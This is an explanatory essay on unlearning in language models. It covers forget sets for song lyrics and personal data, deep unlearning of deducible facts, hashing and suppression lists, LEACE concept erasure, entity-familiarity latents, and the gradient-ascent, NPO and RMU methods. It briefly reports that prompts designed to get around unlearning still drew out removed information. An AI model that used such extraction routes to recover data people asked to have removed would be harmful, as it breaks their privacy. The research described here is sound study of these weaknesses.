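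Ideally, the forget set would contain whatever in the training data makes these windows extractable. A work's corpus footprint is all the passages that help the model recite it, including quotations and fragments far from the original source. Jha and colleagues looked for the footprint of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a corpus used in the later training of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Matches of at least five words cover 94.2 per cent of the lyrics and are spread over at least 147 documents. Matches of at least 25 words cover 56.4 per cent. The lyrics appear in a Python program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a restaurant review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich.

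These figures are a rough guide to what the forget set should contain. Exact matching misses translations, paraphrases and even copies with different punctuation, and it counts five-word phrases that match by coincidence. A matching document may also have had no effect on the model's ability to recite the song. Jha and colleagues find that the most extractable passages tend to be those with the most matches, such as choruses, but they don't claim that any particular document is responsible.

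Some of the footprint can be older than the work. "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, came out after the Olmo corpus was complete, yet matches of at least seven words cover about 20 per cent of it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. To remove every passage that supports the song, a company would have to remove the poem too. Two models that predate another of his songs, "Drive", give high probabilities to parts of its chorus, which is so repetitive that the first 100 characters of a window are nearly enough to predict the next 100. No forget set can fix this, since the models never trained on the song.

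### What search found, and what the exact text didn't solve

Jha and colleagues call the person or program that turns a request into a forget set a "curator". Their simplest curators use BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For each requested work, the program retrieves the 100 best-matching passages and cuts them into at most 128 windows. An unlearning method called SimNPO then makes the second half of each window less probable.

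With BM25 search over part of Olmo 3's main training data, the number of extractable windows fell by an average of 21.4 per cent for the requested works and 23.4 per cent for the works the model was supposed to keep. Results varied widely across the six models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions were 28.9 per cent for the requested works and 51.2 per cent for the others. For Qwen3-8B, both were around 2 per cent. The corpus came from the Olmo models' training data and was only a proxy for that of the other four models. But having the right corpus didn't guarantee success, because the reduction for requested works was 43.1 per cent in the larger Olmo model and 1 per cent in the smaller one.

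To see whether search was the problem, Jha and colleagues tried an "evaluation-aware" curator, which skips the search and uses every window of the requested works as the forget set. Extractable windows fell by 99.4 per cent for the requested works, but also by 86.3 per cent for the works to be kept. Average scores on six tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, dropped by 5.5 percentage points, and accuracy on the questions about the songs and books dropped by 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost its extractable windows from every song and book in the benchmark.

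The unlearning method matters as much as the curator. The table shows average reductions for three of the models, first for the requested works and then for the works to be kept. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that gives lower scores to the unwanted words, while RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set.

| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
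| BM25 search | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Exact-phrase search | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| Evaluation-aware | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The forget sets from BM25 search looked almost useless with SimNPO and almost complete with UNDIAL, so the search alone doesn't explain weak suppression. With the evaluation-aware forget set, UNDIAL barely changed the average score for general ability, while SimNPO lowered it by 5.1 points. But every combination of forget set and method that strongly suppressed the requested works suppressed the other works nearly as much.

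Jha and colleagues think the exact text didn't give a clean forget set because songs and books share so much language that the passages supporting one also support others. Their experiment suggests two further reasons. First, the retain set in every run came from Wikipedia, so nothing in the training directly protected the other songs. Second, a song's text includes more than the part a model has memorised. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evaluation-aware forget set contained 8,513 windows, of which only 599 were extractable before unlearning. The model couldn't readily recite the other 93 per cent or so, and lowering the probability of that text may have made it worse at reproducing lyrics in general. Some developers might welcome this if they want to stop a model from copying any published text, but it doesn't meet a request to remove one song and spare the rest.

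### Asking for too little or too much

The same mismatch can arise when someone asks a company to remove personal information. The man who posted on a medical forum can list his diagnoses, but he can't see which of them the model memorised. *Confess What You Know* calls this problem forget-set misalignment and tests it on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, the experimenters trained the model on ten question-and-answer pairs and requested the removal of only five. They held back another five pairs so that they could later request the removal of facts the model had never learned. They also trained the model on facts about the other 180 authors, which it was supposed to retain.

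In the first test, the forget set contained only the five requested pairs for each author. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the right answers to the requested questions had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. For the five omitted pairs about the same people, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but it also fell from 0.995 to 0.658 for the authors the model was supposed to remember. The drop for the omitted pairs was therefore little more than the general damage, so unlearning some facts about a person had hardly spread to the rest. If the man forgets to mention one diagnosis, the procedure probably won't remove it.

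In the other test, the experimenters added the five untaught pairs to each request. This barely improved removal of the facts the model had learned, which ended at a probability of 0.292. But the probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 in the first test.

The reason lies in how gradient ascent changes weights. The gradient $g$ of a set of examples records how strongly each weight affects the model's error on them, and in which direction. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the forget set $F$ changes the error on another set $D$ by approximately

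$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D)\approx\eta\,\langle g_F,\,g_D\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is large and positive when both sets depend on the same weights in the same way, so that worsening one worsens the other. If the forget set is half taught and half untaught, the damage to the retained facts is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{retained})\approx\frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{taught}},\,g_{\text{retained}}\rangle+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\langle g_{\text{untaught}},\,g_{\text{retained}}\rangle$$

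For example, a model with only two weights might have gradients of (3, 0) for the taught facts, (1, 4) for the untaught facts and (0, 2) for the retained ones. The inner products with the retained gradient are 0 and 8, so all the damage comes from the untaught facts. *Confess What You Know* measured both terms throughout unlearning and found the untaught one much larger.

This makes sense if a memorised fact leaves traces in the weights that other facts don't depend on much. Suppose the man's request includes a penicillin allergy he never mentioned online. The model has no memory of the allergy to erase, so gradient ascent can only make "penicillin" a less likely answer by altering whatever the model uses to answer questions about allergies, or about people generally. Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers that are already unlikely. For a single token, the size of the push on its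 score is $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. The push is 0.005 for a memorised token at 0.995 and 0.7 for an unfamiliar one at 0.3, which is 140 times as large.

### Building the forget set from the model's answers

One way to find out what a model has memorised is to prompt it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RWKU*, on this idea. The unlearning procedure receives only the model and a person's name, with a short description if the name is ambiguous. They withhold the original documents because finding every document behind a piece of knowledge is very hard, and because handing over private documents for unlearning could leak them again. In their solution, the model first writes texts about the person, and an ordinary unlearning method then uses these texts as the forget set.

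The benchmark covers 200 famous people, with 13,131 probes for knowledge that should be gone and 11,379 for related knowledge that should remain. Using famous people makes the job easier, because a name is enough to get a lot of text from the model. For an obscure person, the model might produce very little or invent most of what it says.

*Confess What You Know* tries to improve on these self-generated texts with a method called CONFS, short for "confession to forget set". "Confession" is a metaphor, since the method samples the model's answers and doesn't assume that the model has self-knowledge in the philosophical sense. The method has four main stages.

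1. **Confession.** A program gives the model only the person's name and tells it to recall everything about them, including obscure details, without inventing any. It does this five times, because the answers vary.
2. **Splitting into triplets.** A second model, GPT-4o, breaks each claim into facts with a subject, a relation and an object. From the claim that Donald Trump has a degree in economics from the Wharton School, it can make separate facts about the school, the degree and the subject he studied.
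3. **Reconfession.** Some objects have further details of their own. If the model has named a book by the person, for example, the program can ask when it came out. The model gives a value or answers "unknown".
4. **Consistency check.** GPT-4o turns the facts into questions with answers, and the program puts each question to the original model five times. A third model estimates the probability that each reply contradicts the recorded answer. The pair goes into the forget set if the average is below 0.7.

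The consistency check is fairly lenient. If three of the five replies have a contradiction probability of 0.9 and two have 0.1, the average is 0.58 and the pair stays in. The check also doesn't test for truth. If the model's replies consistently give the man's home as Leeds when he lives in York, the false address goes into the forget set. *Confess What You Know* defends this on the grounds that the model would give the same address to anyone who asked. The forget set therefore contains what the model reliably outputs about a person, whether or not it appeared in any training document.

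For the 20 TOFU authors, the experimenters could compare the forget sets with the 400 question-and-answer pairs the model had been trained on. The consistency check cut the CONFS forget set from 757 pairs to 300, and these matched 37.8 per cent of the taught facts. Forget sets made in the style of *RWKU* contained 4,000 pairs but matched only 15.8 per cent.

Even in the CONFS forget set, 54 per cent of the facts were ones the model had not been taught, compared with 68 per cent for the *RWKU*-style sets and 91 per cent for a simpler method that only prompts a language model for facts about each author. These figures are probably too high, because the matching was strict. For example, the model had learned that Rajeev Majumdar was born in Dhaka, but a CONFS question that described him as "located" in Dhaka didn't count as a match. Still, CONFS clearly hadn't recovered a clean list of what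 the model had memorised.

The CONFS forget set did less damage than the *RWKU*-style set. With CONFS, gradient ascent lowered the average probability of the target answers from 0.990 to 0.372 and that of the retained answers from 0.989 to 0.621. With the *RWKU*-style set, they ended at 0.385 and 0.368. But gradient ascent with the original 400 pairs lowered them to 0.303 and 0.331, so a perfectly matched forget set harmed the retained answers more than the flawed CONFS set did. Misalignment therefore can't be the only cause of damage, and as with the song lyrics, exact knowledge of the target didn't make the unlearning selective. On the first ten real people in *RWKU*, combining CONFS with gradient ascent made little difference, lowering the score for recovering target answers to direct questions from 0.065 to 0.060.

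### What a confession leaves out, and what it leaves behind

CONFS can list only what its questions bring out. If the man posted under a username, the model might complete one of his posts when given the first sentence but produce nothing when given his real name. An earlier attempt at unlearning could also have taught the model to refuse questions about him even though its weights still hold the posts. Jin and colleagues found that fill-in-the-blank questions and prompts designed to get around unlearning still drew out information that models no longer gave when asked directly. *Confess What You Know* restricts its method to facts about people and other named things, and says that long narratives and instructions would need a different approach.

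A thorough confession also creates a privacy risk. Before the request, the model's knowledge of a person was spread through its weights, but afterwards the company also has a written list of it. In the TOFU test, the list has about 15 questions and answers per person. If the company uses GPT-4o to organise the claims, it also sends them to OpenAI. *Confess What You Know* points out that the procedure reveals only what the model had already memorised, but a list of someone's diagnoses is much easier to read and copy than a set of weights. The texts that models write about people for *RWKU* create the same risk, even though the method was meant to avoid handling private documents.

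The company can limit this risk by organising the claims with open models on its own computers, which do this almost as well as GPT-4o, and by deleting the list once the unlearning is finished. But if it later wants to check whether the facts are gone, it will need that list or a similar one. So this method requires a representation of the target that is far more detailed than an account number or a row number. Somebody has to hold that representation for a while, though the unlearned model doesn't have to contain it.

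### Facts that can be deduced from other facts

A forget set can include every statement of a fact and still leave the fact recoverable. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with three invented people. Suppose a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still holds that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can ask for those two facts and deduce the third. The deduction uses the rule

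$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\wedge(Y,\text{father},Z)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y)$$

with Camila as $X$, Wyatt as $Y$ and Xavier as $Z$. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning to exclude such deductions. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model holds, $\mathcal{R}$ a set of rules, and $U$ the facts that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure $\Omega(K\setminus U,\mathcal{R})$ contains all the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by the rules. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ if

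$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\ \mathcal{R})$$

In the example, it's enough to remove the target and one of the two supporting facts, either who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is. The request doesn't determine which. Either choice gives a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that it contains no fact that could safely stay in the model. Larger families offer more choices. Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, their search program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

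They measure success by the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. A method that removes only the statement about Camila's child scores one half, although the fact is still fully deducible. They tested four unlearning methods on four language models, unlearning a single fact at a time. The methods could remove the fact itself without much damage, but they either left it deducible or removed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. Larger models did somewhat better.

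Deep unlearning requires removing more than the retraining standard does. If a developer retrains without the documents that mention Camila's child, the new model will still learn from other documents who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is. Whether to remove those facts too is a policy decision that affects other people, since Xavier may not want a model to forget that he is Wyatt's father.

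CONFS wouldn't reliably find the supporting facts, because it makes the named person the subject of every triplet. A confession about Camila might include her husband and child, and the company could remove both facts. But the model might also store the fact that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which has Wyatt as its subject and directly implies the target.

Wu and colleagues could search for minimal sets because they had written every fact and rule themselves. Nobody has a complete list of the facts and rules in a real language model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from the target to the premises that support it and deciding which to cut. That search can't start from a row number, because whoever or whatever carries it out needs the content of the target fact and enough knowledge of the surrounding facts to see how they imply it.

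## How much a recogniser must know

An account number is enough to delete a man's forum posts, but making a fact impossible to deduce requires understanding it. The argument's second and third premises treat both the account number and the understanding as representations of the target, and therefore as retained knowledge of it. But an account number represents very little of the target, and the amount can be measured.

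### From a record number to the full content

Representations of a target range from pointers, such as record numbers, to the full content. Fingerprints and boundaries, such as classifiers, fall in between. A fingerprint is a code that a fixed rule computes from the content, so the same content always gives the same code. The rule is usually a hash function, and the only practical way to recover the content from its code is to guess the content and check whether the codes match.

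Suppose a company has a table of 10,000 customers in random order, each with a ten-digit phone number, all such numbers being equally likely. There are ten billion possible numbers, so each carries $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33.2$ bits. Someone who wants to single out one customer's number could store any of the following.

| What someone keeps | Bits about the phone number | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
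| The record number, 4,217 | 0 | 10 billion |
| A boundary, "starts with 415" | about 10 | 10 million |
| A 20-bit fingerprint | 20 | about 9,500 |
| A 128-bit hash | 33.2 | 1 |
| The phone number | 33.2 | 1 |

The record number takes about 13.3 bits to write down. Anyone with the table can use it to look up the phone number, but nobody else can learn anything about the phone number from it, because the records are in random order. If the company had sorted the table by phone number, record 5,000 would almost certainly contain a number within 200 million of five billion.

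A 20-bit fingerprint has 1,048,576 possible values, so about 9,500 of the ten billion phone numbers share each one. A boundary can carry more or less information than this, depending on how many candidates it accepts. The 128-bit hash is longer than the phone number and contains all 33.2 bits of information in it, because the chance that any other phone number has the same hash is negligible. The last two rows of the table therefore hold the same information and differ only in the work needed to read it.

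### Recognition plus search

A perfect recogniser accepts only its target, so anyone who has one and a list of candidates that includes the target can recover the target by trying each candidate until the recogniser accepts one. This search can take little work. For example, if the recogniser compares a phone number's hash with a stored one, a computer that checks ten million hashes a second could try every ten-digit number in about 17 minutes.

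If the recogniser also accepts a fraction $\varphi$ of wrong candidates, a search through $N$ candidates leaves about

$$1+\varphi\,(N-1)$$

of them. With ten billion candidates, even one mistake in a million leaves about 10,000 wrong numbers besides the right one. With the company's 10,000 customers as the candidates, the same recogniser would probably leave only the right one. A multiple-choice question provides a list of perhaps four, so a very crude recogniser can answer it.

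How much a recogniser reveals therefore depends on how many candidates the searcher has and how quickly they can try each one. If the company uses a deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second, a single computer would need about 32 years to try all the phone numbers, but only 17 minutes to try those of the 10,000 customers. The number of candidates depends on what the searcher already knows, as well as on the target's length. Nobody can list every possible forum post of 500 characters, so a hash of one reveals almost nothing to a stranger. But someone who already has the whole post except for the name of the illness could complete it by trying a few hundred diagnoses.

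Searching is much easier with a recogniser that gives partial credit. A thief may need ten billion attempts to open a lock that responds only to the full ten-digit code, but at most 100 if the lock clicks after each correct digit. A language model gives this kind of partial credit because it scores every possible next token separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{125}$ possible passages of 25 tokens. A program can still build up a memorised one in 25 steps by taking the most probable token each time, so recognising and reciting are nearly the same ability for text that a model has learned word for word.

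So whether the third premise holds depends on the case. Keeping a long hash of a phone number is close to keeping the number itself, but the same kind of hash of a long random password is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the password.

### Why companies keep the details of people who object

Under data protection law, respecting someone's wishes can require keeping a record of that person. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations, in its guidance *Respect people's preferences*, to put the details of anyone who objects to direct marketing on a suppression list instead of deleting them.

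The ICO gives the example of a person who asks a company not to call again. The company deletes the number. A few months later it buys a list of phone numbers that includes the same one and calls the person again, which breaks the UK's rules on electronic marketing. If the company had kept the number on a suppression list, it could have checked the purchased numbers against that list.

That guidance says the law doesn't strictly require such a list. The ICO's *Using marketing lists* is more forceful, saying organisations must not simply delete an objector's details. The ICO's *Right to object* describes suppression as retaining "just enough information" to respect the person's preference. If a customer objects and also asks for erasure, the company deletes everything except the small amount on the list. The customer has no automatic right to have that deleted too, because the ICO doesn't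 count the list as marketing. The company keeps it to comply with the objection.

The company must keep part of what it has been asked to forget because the data can come back from outside, so the example supports the argument less than it appears to. The company needed only a record number to delete the man's number from its own table, and could then throw that record number away, but it needs a way to recognise his number to keep it out of every list it might buy in future. An AI company that removes the man's posts from one model faces this second problem only if it might collect them again for the next model.

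The company could store short fingerprints instead of phone numbers. Suppose 1,000 people have objected and the company buys a list of 100,000 new numbers. With 20-bit fingerprints, each new number has roughly a one in a thousand chance of matching an objector's by chance, so the company would wrongly skip about 95 people when making marketing calls, which would do little harm. If a thief stole the fingerprints, each would match about 9,500 possible phone numbers. But a thief who also had the company's old customer table could match most of the fingerprints to one person each.

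### Hashed personal data

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argue in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that hashing does not make personal data anonymous, though companies have often claimed it does. They cite Ed Felten, a former FTC chief technologist, who wrote in 2012 that guessing and checking could reverse the hash of a US Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The staff think it would now take seconds.

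A reader commenting on Felten's original FTC post asked whether hashed email addresses might be safer, since their length varies and there are so many possible ones. The FTC's later case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, suggests why that doesn't help much. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook hashed email addresses of people seeking counselling, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. A company with a list of its own users' addresses can hash those and look for matches, without trying every possible address.

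In the FTC's case against Nomi, a firm that tracked shoppers, recognising phones was enough to cause the harm, without recovering their identifying numbers. Nomi hashed the numbers that phones transmit when they look for a network. Each phone had the same hash every time it appeared, so Nomi could track a shopper without reversing the hash or knowing the shopper's name.

European law has put more weight on who receives the data. The National Law Review describes a case in which an independent assessor received information about shareholders and creditors with codes in place of their names. The EU's Court of Justice considered it essential to ask whether the recipient could identify the people. If the recipient had no means of doing so, the data could count as anonymous for that recipient. This fits the rule about search, since a code can identify a person only to someone with the right list.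 FTC staff are stricter and accept data as anonymous only if nobody can ever connect it to a person again.

### Erasing a direction

A recogniser can also record where some information was without keeping any of it. The clearest example comes from concept erasure, which removes a feature such as gender from the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each input. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a method that does this with a single formula.

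Suppose a network represents each person's biography by two numbers, and only the first is related to gender. Erasing the direction (1, 0) means multiplying each pair by the matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns both (3, 5) and (−7, 5) into (0, 5), so nobody can tell from the result which of the two it came from, even with the matrix. The matrix still shows which direction was erased, since it sends (1, 0) to zero. Someone could use the matrix to find the gender information in the original pairs, but the edited pairs contain nothing along that direction.

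In practice, the direction has to come from labelled examples. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average representation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation $X$ and the label $Z$. If $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the matrix of covariances before the edit, an erasing matrix $P$ therefore has to satisfy $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. Many matrices do, and LEACE picks the edit that changes the representations least on average:

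$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ then picks out the part of $x$ that correlates with the label, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

For example, suppose the two numbers have averages of 0, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1, and only the first is related to gender. The simple matrix would turn (3, 1) into (0, 1), but LEACE turns it into (1, 1), because the second number partly predicts the first and LEACE replaces the first with that prediction. The average squared change is 2 with the simple matrix and 1 with LEACE, and both reduce the covariance with gender to zero.

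The developer needs the labels only to fit the formula, which then works on new inputs whose gender nobody has recorded. After fitting it, the developer can delete the labelled examples and keep only a direction, without needing the recogniser that identified gender.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies represented by BERT, an older language model. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The profession classifier had recognised people's professions at different rates for women and men, and erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting that classifier to the edited data raised the gap again, to 0.158.

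Two groups can have equal averages and still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal averages over everyone from equal averages within each category of the task. Women's average might be higher than men's among nurses and lower among surgeons, with the differences cancelling out overall. The paper also points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal. If one group has the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 and everyone in the other has 0, both averages are 0, but a member of the first group outranks a member of the second three times out of four. A nonlinear rule that checks whether the value is 0 separates the groups perfectly.

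Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear method of extracting a concept without damaging the data, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, which supports the premise that removal needs recognition. They allow an exception when a known program generated the data, because it may then be possible to cut the link between the concept and the data directly. Leaving a record out of training is similar, because nobody has to know what traces the record would have left.

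LEACE also edits a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Erasing information about parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. So even a narrow edit can do a lot of damage if the model relies on the erased concept.

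### Familiar names and known facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models separate recognising a thing from knowing about it. They asked a model from Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

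They then examined the model's internal numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a combination of many "latents", few of which are active at once. For each latent, they compared how often it was active on unknown and known names, and picked the one with the best worst case across the four types of entity:

$$\text{unknown-entity latent}=\arg\max_{j}\ \min_{t}\ \big(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\big)$$

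where $f_{j,t}$ is the fraction of names of type $t$ on which latent $j$ is active. They found a known-entity latent in the same way. The known latent is active for the film "12 Angry Men" and the unknown one for the invented "20 Angry Men". Since the same latent responds to players, songs and cities, it can't contain the facts about any of them. It's a boundary between names the model can say something about and names it can't.

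Ferrando and colleagues changed these signals by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's internal numbers. Turning up the unknown-entity latent made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-entity latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. In both players' cases, the signal no longer matched whether the model had stored facts about the player. Steering with the unknown-entity latent also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that normally fetch facts about it.

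In another test, they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-entity direction $d$:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-W d^{\mathsf T}d$$

If $d$ were (1, 0), this would be the same as multiplying by the erasing matrix in the two-number example. Refusals fell sharply after the edit, which removed a signal for unfamiliarity but added no knowledge of the unfamiliar names.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations with a user, and features for known entities and answers suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model normally says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned these features down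 for a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical".

The same split can occur without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. It had apparently recognised the name but lacked the fact. But turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

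### What follow-up experiments changed

That last worry was justified for the Gemma latents. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering, and the share of unknown-entity questions that the model declined rose from 33 to 79 per cent. They then set the unknown-entity latent, at the name only, to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text, and the share rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A value beyond anything seen on ordinary text raised it by 12 points. They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's value from one to the other. This shifted refusals by only about 12 per cent of the usual difference between them, which is also compatible with no effect.

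So steering shows that the latent can control refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. Che and Li also tested whether the known-entity latent carries any facts. Over 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the full name of something, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare abbreviation (BFP4F). Copying the model's whole internal state at the name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity latent strengthened the signal of familiarity but recovered none.

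Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found the same separation with Polish names in newer models. Simple classifiers, trained on the models' internal numbers just before the models answered, distinguished real people and places from invented ones in all four model families. Names could be recognisable as real even when a model could answer few questions about them. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered correctly only 16 per cent of the time even for the most popular tenth of the real names. In Gemma-4-12B, adding or subtracting one familiarity direction at one layer moved refusals from 24 to 100 per cent for well-known names and from 73 per cent to zero for unknown ones. As with the older Gemma model, an effect of this size doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses the direction to decide whether to refuse.

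Signals for one entity may be more closely tied to the facts about it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven language models for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about its entity without affecting recall of facts about others. For most entities, activating the neuron made the model recall the right facts even when the prompt didn't name the entity. The evidence was weaker in other model families.

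An entity cell of this kind behaves like a record number in a table. A single neuron is unlikely to contain everything the model knows about a person, but it can point the rest of the model to those facts. Silencing the neuron would block the model's usual route to the facts but could leave them in the other weights.

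## What unlearning methods recognise, and what they leave in the model

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust whichever weights affect the model's behaviour on a forget set that the developer supplies, without first looking for a neuron that represents the unwanted facts. Whoever chose the text in that set has already identified what to remove. Training the model to treat this text differently can also teach it to distinguish the text from other text, and experiments on several methods suggest that it does. The model may therefore still recognise the text after the developer deletes the forget set.

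### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that should follow it, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to $y$. Ordinary training raises this quantity. The algorithm makes no judgement about what belongs to the target, and it lowers the probability of everything in the files. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence about when the author of an invented book was born. Gradient ascent penalises the phrase "was born in" along with the year, although only the year is private.

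This loss has no lowest value. When a probability falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, its logarithm falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and it can keep falling for as long as the training runs. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a loss that levels off:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho^{\beta}\big)\Big]$$

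Here $\rho$ is the probability that the model now gives to $y$, divided by the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off. NPO's gradient is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$ times that of gradient ascent. At the start $\rho$ is 1, so the two gradients are equal. With $\beta=1$, once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, NPO's gradient is only about 2 per cent as large. Developers combine either loss with a second term that penalises changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set.

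The developer can delete the frozen copy and the forget set after training, so the argument that unlearning keeps what it removes looks wrong in this respect.

However, Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU that found something like a recogniser inside the unlearned model. The experiment compared the model's internal representations of three groups of invented authors, all from the same source and alike in style: those it had to forget, those it had to retain, and others it had never seen. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but the forgotten ones formed a cluster far from both. Retraining a model without the forgotten authors should not separate them from other unfamiliar authors in this way. The separation tended to be clearer when unlearning worked better.

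Ren and colleagues also put questions about forgotten authors next to ordinary ones. The combined representation moved towards the forgotten cluster, and the model became worse at answering the ordinary question. They conclude that the forget text acts as a signal that triggers ignorant behaviour. This is unsurprising because the loss rewards errors when certain text is in the prompt, and a model can produce those errors by detecting the text, without losing anything it learned from that text.

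### Pushing activations towards a random vector

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations instead of its answers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

1. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and chooses one of its layers.
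2. A program draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and multiplies it by a constant $c$.
3. When the model processes forget text, training moves the activations at that layer towards $c\mathbf{u}$.
4. When the model processes other text, training holds the activations close to those of the frozen copy.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|\mathbf{z}_\theta(x)-c\mathbf{u}\big\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|\mathbf{z}_\theta(x)-\mathbf{z}_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

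where $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $D_r$ is the retain set, and the two $\alpha$s set the balance between forgetting and retaining. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10. If the word "pathogen" produces the activation (3, 1), training moves it towards (6, 8). If "village" produces (2, 5), training keeps it there. Every word of the forget text has the same target, so the more closely the model reaches it, the less the later layers can tell one word from another.

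The developer can then discard the forget set, the frozen copy and the random vector. But the first part of the model now has to map activations for some text to $c\mathbf{u}$ and leave those for other text alone, so it has to distinguish the two kinds of text. The loss also depends only on activations at the chosen layer, so it has no gradient with respect to the weights in later layers. Facts stored in those weights remain, although the model can no longer retrieve them in the usual way.

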